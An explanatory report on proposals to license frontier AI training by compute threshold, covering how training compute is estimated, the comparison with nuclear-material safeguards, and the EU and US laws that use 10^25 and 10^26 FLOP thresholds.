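# Licensing frontier AI training by compute threshold: the nuclear-material model, notification, pre-release testing and the objections

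## Training compute, frontier models and degrees of oversight

Frontier AI licensing would require companies to get a government's permission to train, use or release the most powerful AI models. The usual proposal identifies those models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer whose model exceeded a set threshold would have to notify a regulator, submit the model to independent tests and obtain a license. Some versions are based on the controls for uranium and plutonium. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of the US Congress had by early December 2026 proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, one of which would create a licensing system.

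A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write, program and answer questions, whereas older systems each did one job. Every law that uses the term "frontier model" defines it differently.

### From data to release

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a plan for combining them, called its architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the output becomes useful. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model without asking the company that paid for the training.

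Developers first collect and clean the data, then split the text into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

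Fine-tuning adapts the base model to a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good outputs, which are judged either by people or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. The stage after pre-training is called post-training. Outsiders who have the weights can use the same methods, so a model's behavior can change after it leaves its developer.

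Next, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. Such filters are not part of the weights, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

Deployment can be internal, for the company's own staff and research, or external, for customers. Outsiders usually know little about internal use. For external release, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but it can't then recall the model, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily. A regulator can therefore step in before the training run, before internal use and before release.

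### FLOP and the formula C = 6ND

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP is a count of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the count to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at its peak. Running at that rate for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Some 10,000 such chips would have to run at that rate for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

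Nobody needs to watch the chips to estimate the total. For a dense model, one in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting what happens to a single weight when the model processes a single token; *CWM* (2025), a technical paper on an open-weight coding model, spells out the count. On the way forward, the computer multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations. On the way back it has to work out how the error depends on the weight, so as to correct it, and also how the error depends on the incoming number, so as to pass the correction to earlier layers. Each of those costs another two. Two plus four is six, for every weight and every token.

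PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines give its training compute as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of the passages in the training data, but this matters little at ordinary lengths. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Many recent models, unlike dense ones, route each token through only some of their weights,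 and for those N should include only the weights each token uses.

Northmere, a hypothetical company, plans to train a dense model with one trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which will take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieve. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20 to 60 percent for language models. With 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of it, Northmere's run would last about 58 days. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

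Which operations to count is more open to dispute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The 2024 percentages are a weak guide to current models, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step.

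### What scaling laws say

Regulators are interested in the count because of a regularity that researchers found by experiment. When a model predicts the next token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in two would have a loss of 0.69, and at one in ten the loss would be 2.30. Researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of the training data.

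Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With the compute well divided between a larger model and more data, the curve was

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The loss falls predictably as compute grows, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. A developer can therefore fit the curve on small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. The gains come slowly, though, and at that rate halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. They also shrink if the developer enlarges the model without adding data, or adds data without enlarging the model.

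A scaling law applies to a given training method, and training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found better algorithms for language models to be worth a doubling of compute every nine months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that since early 2026 pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's figures track loss by date, so they don't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

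Loss also differs from the ability to do a task. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss does not cover. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless proposes loss as a common measure for safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

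### Degrees of oversight

Governments can do a lot short of licensing. The table shows how seven degrees of oversight, from lightest to heaviest, would apply to Northmere's planned model.

| Degree | What Northmere must do | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing. It may publish its safety tests or keep them to itself. | Training and release go ahead. |
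| Registration | Enter its name and data centers on a government list and keep the entry current. | Training and release go ahead. Officials know that Northmere exists, but not what it is training. |
| Notification | Report this particular run and its estimated 2 × 10^26 FLOP. | Training and release go ahead. |
| Mandatory testing | Give an independent evaluator access to the model before release and send the results to the regulator. | Release goes ahead after the tests, even if the results are bad. |
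| License to release | Train the model, then apply for permission to release it. | The finished model stays inside the company. |
| License to train | Apply before the run begins. | The run never starts. |
| Prohibition | Refrain from training at this scale. It has nothing to apply for. | The run remains illegal. |

Real rules rarely match one row exactly. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents on how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes most such efforts as voluntary. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the AI Act's compute threshold, or once the developer expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have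 the government license the outside organizations that check developers, rather than the models themselves, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license to release a model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would apply earlier in development, since a federal AI testing center could limit the inputs used to build a frontier model. In Hashim and colleagues' reading, it could also ban fully automated AI research, whatever the size of the model.

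Notification and licensing may involve the same form, office and facts, but they differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Suppose Northmere files its papers on March 1 and the regulator, short of staff, never opens them. Under a duty to notify, the training run starts on schedule, and an official who wanted to stop it would have to find a legal power, assemble reasons and issue an order. Under a license to train, the run cannot start without approval, so Northmere has to press for a decision, supply more evidence or go to court.

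A power to block releases falls between licensing and notification. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and Senate negotiators were working on a similar power in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under such a power, a release goes ahead unless officials act to stop it. A license that takes effect automatically when the regulator misses a deadline is, in this respect, closer to notification with a waiting period.

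A review that is voluntary on paper can also come close to a release license in practice, as it did for OpenAI. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, describes the White House's pre-release review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary. Yet OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly after the administration approved, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

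### The full regime, its supporters and its opponents

Licensing proposals describe a four-step process. First, a compute threshold determines whom the rules cover. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover Northmere's run but almost certainly not a university's experiments. Northmere would then notify the regulator, giving its estimate and the basis for it. Next, independent evaluators would test the model, partly by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make it do harm or reveal dangerous abilities. Finally, the regulator would weigh the results and grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. Proposals differ on whether the developer needs the license before training, before internal use or only before release. Some add a capability threshold, a trigger based on what a model can demonstrably do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

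Oversight in general has wider support than licensing. Schiff's bill is the clearest endorsement of a license in Congress. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, but would use better measures of risk to choose safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement does not ask for licensing. Opponents of licensing include many developers of open-weight models, who could not take a model back if a regulator withdrew its license, and companies that fear delay, cost and losing ground to foreign rivals. Lighter rules have also met resistance. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that defined frontier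 models by compute, and Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Other critics object to using compute as the measure. The researcher Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete.

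## How nuclear material is controlled and what the comparison with AI supports

Much of the case for licensing AI by the size of a training run comes from the way governments control uranium and plutonium, which they do at two levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but it does not issue licenses. National regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, license the companies and laboratories that hold the material. People who call for nuclear-style control of AI may mean either level, and a developer's obligations would be very different under each.

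### What states declare and what inspectors check

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A power reactor runs on uranium enriched to a few percent, and a weapon takes about 90 percent. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be extracted at a reprocessing plant. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent upward, and groups it with plutonium as "direct use" material, which a bomb-maker would not have to enrich further.

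A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. "Safeguards" here means accounting and inspection, not the protections a developer builds into an AI model. The state declares its material and keeps a national accounting system, with separate records for each area of a plant. It also gives the IAEA preliminary information about any new plant as soon as it decides to build, and then sends the design.

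Inspectors then compare the books with the material. The basic sum is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 80 kg left. If inspectors measure 79.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because no measurement is exact and some material sticks in the pipes, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to assess them statistically. Its 2001 glossary gives two standards for the probability of detecting a diversion through accounting, 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low"), and a false-alarm rate of usually 5 percent or less. Inspectors also count fuel assemblies, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They have to allow for the possibility that a state falsifies its records, borrows material from another plant for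 the inspection or replaces real fuel with dummies.

These checks show whether a declaration is correct, but they provide little evidence about whether it is complete. Around 1991, inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states that had signed comprehensive agreements, most famously Iraq. The IAEA began reworking its system in 1993, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places beyond the declared plants.

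Safeguards do not apply equally to all countries. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, voluntarily offer selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### How eight kilograms leads to a monthly inspection

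The IAEA uses two numbers to decide how closely to watch a stock of nuclear material. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming the necessary equipment is ready and tested. The table combines the quantities and conversion times from the 2022 glossary with the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

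| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

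The agency tries to inspect often enough that nobody could take a significant quantity and make bomb parts from it before the next check. Its monthly goal for plutonium metal falls short of that standard, because the conversion can take as little as a week. The agency may inspect less often in states that have the Additional Protocol and a clean overall finding.

Iran, for example, has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but they have been unable to since June 2025, when Israel and the United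 States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the least material that will make a bomb. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg. Moore calculates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which an agency chronically short of money could hardly afford. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. The 8 kg figure therefore depends partly on what member states are willing to pay for.

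### Domestic licenses and export controls

In the United States, with a few exceptions, nobody may own, possess, use or transfer "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) without an NRC license. The rule is in *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*, part of the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR).

A laboratory that wants to work with plutonium therefore starts by getting a license. Once it has a gram, it must also keep records and report to the government, under a separate part of the eCFR. More than 15 grams puts it in Category III and more than 500 grams in Category II. It reaches Category I at 2,000 grams, and there a further set of accounting rules applies, eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*. The top category begins where

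grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

and the uranium-235 counts only if it is in highly enriched uranium. A laboratory with 3,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium scores 5,500 and is in Category I, though neither stock would put it there alone.

US nuclear law requires a license for almost any amount of material and imposes heavier duties for larger amounts. Compute thresholds generally don't scale duties this way. A rule with a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP imposes all its duties at once when a developer crosses the line. A closer copy of the nuclear model would have several thresholds, with record-keeping required at a low one and a license at a high one.

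Supplier states add their own controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear goods, including "dual-use" equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe US arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent proliferation. The partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. The supplier can therefore withhold fuel, and an international regime needs leverage of this kind, though a domestic licensing authority does not.

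### Which part of AI corresponds to uranium

| Nuclear system | Usual AI counterpart | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Chips also run finished models and do much other computing. |
| Fissile material | Training compute | Compute is work done over time, and nobody can store it in a vault. |
| Enrichment plant | Data center | The same building can train a model one month and serve customers the next. |
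| Weapon | Model weights | Weights copy at almost no cost, and most of their uses are harmless. |

The second row poses the most difficulty for the comparison. Inspectors can weigh the same kilogram of plutonium repeatedly, but once a training run ends, only the model weights, records and chips remain, and the chips may already be in use for something else. Training compute is more like the work an enrichment plant does than the uranium it produces.

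One can also treat the chips as the fissile material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) does this in proposing a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Another option is to treat the weights as the fissile material, since they are what a thief would steal.

What a license would cover depends on which part of AI is compared to nuclear material. If chips are the uranium, Northmere, the hypothetical company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, needs a license to own 100,000 of them, whatever it does with them. If training is enrichment, it needs a license for the run. If the weights are the material, it needs permission to hold the finished model and further permission to give it to anyone else, so publishing the weights would be an unlicensed transfer to the public.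 Most compute-threshold proposals use training as the trigger for licensing, then add duties on release that make sense only if the weights are the material.

### The argument by analogy

Stated in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Nobody can train a frontier model without a great deal of compute.
2. Compute is scarce enough that governments can keep it from those they have not approved.
3. Governments can detect large concentrations of it.
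4. They can count it.
5. Few companies make it or hold it.
6. Controlling compute controls the danger from AI.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief by independent scientists, makes the first five claims to show that compute is a promising place to check what developers are doing. A case for licensing also needs the sixth claim.

The claim that large amounts of compute are necessary is sound for the first developer to reach a new level of capability. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase, and thought in 2024 that another such jump was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would draw about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The claim is weaker for later developers, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Belfield accepts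 that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites.

Supporters and critics of the nuclear comparison agree that few companies can make advanced AI chips, but they disagree about how much control this allows. The UN board notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, by Belfield's count, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that this dominance is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own chips, and that it doesn't stop chips from spreading, since smugglers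 have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale.

The commentary also contrasts chips with uranium and plutonium, which it says are limited enough in supply for governments to decide who acquires them, but this overstates the difference because uranium ore is fairly common and the hard part is enriching it. Centrifuges and chips are both hard to make, but a determined country can learn how, as Pakistan and Iran did with centrifuges. Controls on equipment slowed the spread of nuclear technology, and they would probably do the same for AI. A domestic license depends less on such controls, because a regulator can fine or close a company in its own territory even if chips leak abroad.

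Finding a facility and measuring its activity are easier to confuse for AI than for nuclear material. A five-gigawatt data center is hard to hide, but an observer who sees the building does not know what it is computing. A finished training run also leaves no traces comparable to the enriched uranium that inspectors can detect in environmental samples. The two standard ways of estimating training compute usually agree to within a factor of two, which is precise enough for a rule. Nuclear accounting is far more precise, but a tenfold gap between a run and the threshold would still be clear. Checking the developer's figure is harder and depends on access to records or chips.

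On the number of actors involved, Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments, and describe an industry of tens of firms and countries. Belfield expects regulators to need to watch only five to ten of the world's largest companies. They are counting different things, since "notable" is a much wider class than "largest yet". Belfield's number is the relevant one for a threshold at the frontier, unless the dangerous models turn out to be the smaller ones.

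### Does controlling the input control the danger?

The sixth premise has the least support. Every nuclear bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so limiting those materials limits the number of bombs, but anyone who obtains the weights from a single training run can copy them without limit. Klyman and Piliero grant that chips are a finite physical input much like fissile material, but they think the comparison fails here because little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

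Defenders reply first that copying strengthens the case for a license, because the time before release is the last point at which a refusal would work. Copying also makes theft more serious. Belfield would have developers protect their weights to rising standards, and cites a RAND scale of five security levels on which no company had reached the third in 2024. The second reply is that models need chips to run as well as to train, so someone with stolen weights and one server can do some harm but cannot run a million copies. This is a good reply to concerns about large-scale misuse but a poor one to concerns about a single dangerous answer, such as help with a pathogen, which takes only one copy.

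Critics also object that AI is general-purpose. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses, mostly commercial, in every sector. Klyman and Piliero add that a reactor operator can make electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, whereas AI has no separate dangerous activity to forbid. For example, a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

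The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear material is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The IAEA's glossary lists a reactor fuel made with recycled plutonium, although they hold that the two bomb-making processes have no peaceful purpose. The glossary also describes how a state may withdraw material from safeguards to power naval vessels, a military use that the safeguards agreements permit. The 20 percent boundary for highly enriched uranium is also a point on a continuous scale. Still, the degree of enrichment is a definite indication of how near the material is to a weapon, whereas training compute indicates only that a model may be capable, not what it can do. Defenders can answer that a threshold is meant to select models for tests that would look for dangerous abilities. That answer supports a duty to test but does not justify refusing a license on the compute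 figure alone.

The next objection is that physics sets how much material a bomb needs, but nothing comparable sets how much compute a dangerous model needs. Moore's account of the significant quantity partly weakens this objection. Governments use 8 kg and 4 kg for the same metal, and the system functions with a figure that its own experts dispute. A regulator can likewise pick a workable compute figure without claiming that danger begins there. But better centrifuges do not reduce the amount of plutonium or uranium-235 a bomb needs. A skilled designer needs less than a beginner, but there is still a minimum. Nobody has found such a minimum for AI, so a compute regulator could not leave its figures unchanged for decades as the IAEA could.

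AI Frontiers argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas an AI model is useful roughly in proportion to how good it is. Models just above and just below any compute threshold therefore differ very little. The commentary allows that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

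### The bargain between states

The nuclear regime also rested on a trade. Under the NPT, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. AI Frontiers calls the supplier side of this trade an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Belfield's version of the trade for AI offers chips and a share of the benefits to countries that accept oversight.

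The main parties do not currently want such a deal. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, China's ambassador warned against forcing countries to take sides over technology and urged them to promote open-source models, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. A literal copy of the IAEA would also make safeguards voluntary for the United States and China, which are among the five states whose nuclear safeguards are voluntary. The two countries held more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in 2024, by Klyman and Piliero's figures.

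Inspection under the bargain has failed in places, and is now failing in Iran. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks. Inspectors had visited only one Iranian site since the 2025 strikes, the Bushehr power reactor.

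Defenders of the model can point out that the regime took decades to build and has done well on the whole. Klyman and Piliero, though critics of the comparison, agree that the world prevented the use and spread of nuclear weapons, and doubt that AI policy will achieve more than a fraction of that. Iran's case counts most against plans for a world agency, because inspectors can go only where a government admits them. A national regulator can get a court order, but only within its own country, and a foreign developer can train the same model abroad without asking permission.

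### An international agency, or only the method

Prominent people have called for an "IAEA for AI", usually with little detail. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the agency, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has cited it as a guide. In February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested that a similar organization could coordinate regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). In September, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Altman's specific requests at the Security Council that month were more modest. He asked for international standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them.

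Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. It would promote research and access, monitor compliance, and later try out inspections of data centers. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in an interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Al Watan's *رقابة عالمية على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) attributes his doubts to the complexity of the systems and the number of developers.

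Other proposals borrow only the method of controlling an input, which needs no world body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The board sees this as a possible basis for licensing developers. Altman's earlier suggestion of an NRC for AI is similar, because the NRC licenses companies under national law. The lack of a bargain between states matters much less for these proposals, but the copying of weights and the drift in compute needs matter just as much as before. A regulator would need security rules to address the first and regular changes to the threshold to address the second.

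Licensing proposals don't have to follow the nuclear model. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asks every country to require a license before development and again before release, but mentions neither an international agency nor compute. Critics of the nuclear comparison don't necessarily oppose approval before release. Klyman and Piliero favor mandatory risk assessments in secure facilities before deployment, modeled on research with dangerous pathogens. AI Frontiers, which rejects the nuclear framework altogether, recommends the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new drug may go on sale, as one of several alternative models.

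## How a training-compute threshold triggers oversight

Laws that use a compute threshold set it at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. Crossing the threshold gives the developer extra duties, mostly to test the model and report on it, but does not make the model illegal. How many developers have these duties depends on the threshold, which operations count towards it, what other criteria the law adds and who can change the figure later.

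### Two worked examples

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The formula C = 6ND gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the developer would have duties under EU law for a model that no American frontier law covers. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, and would have to stop at about 4 trillion to stay under 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about the size of the model in this example.

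The second example starts from the hardware. A cluster has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs at 40 percent of that peak:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At this rate 10^26 FLOP takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, and the cluster passes the EU threshold on the sixth day. These times depend heavily on the 40 percent efficiency figure. At 20 percent the same chips would need 116 days to reach 10^26, and at 60 percent only 39. An official who knows the number of chips and the dates of the run, but not how efficiently the chips ran, could therefore misjudge the total compute by a factor of two or so in either direction. That error matters more for a run close to the threshold than for Northmere, the hypothetical company with 100,000 such chips and a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cross 10^26 about halfway through.

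The law can apply before a training run crosses the compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, a company would become a "frontier developer" once it had started training a model above the threshold, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The EU's duty to notify can also begin before a model reaches the threshold. Companies plan runs of this size in detail, so either rule would usually apply to Northmere from the start of training. The rules are harder to apply to a developer that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 but continues because it likes the results.

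### The thresholds in law

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler noted that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, though researchers estimated that one biological model had passed the lower one. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biological threshold made sense. Specialized biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more groups could cross it, and there was little research on how these tools' abilities grow with compute.

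President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its general threshold.

| Rule | Date | Threshold | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Companies developing such models | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | 10^25 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
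| California SB 53 | 2025 | 10^26 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | 10^26 | Much the same | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | 10^26 | Much the same, with outside audits of large developers | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | 10^26 | Frontier developers, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Bill in the House |

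The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, the main criterion for posing "systemic risk" (ai-act-law.eu). The developer can argue that its model is an exception when it notifies the European Commission, but the Commission can reject the argument (European Commission, *Article 52*). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the argument must be based on what the model can do.

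The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality of the data and the number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A model above the threshold, such as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, may also escape the rules.

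The Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies outside Europe, according to the law firm copy in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The threshold also affects developers of open-weight models. A free and open-source license can exempt them from some documentation duties, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, according to the Commission guidelines that PPC Land reproduces. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

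In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the policy group Future of Privacy Forum compares the three state laws with a federal draft and describes the structure the laws share. A compute threshold determines who is a frontier developer, and a revenue test determines which frontier developers count as large. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses, restrictions and risks by the time it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as deaths, serious injuries or major property damage from a single incident. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

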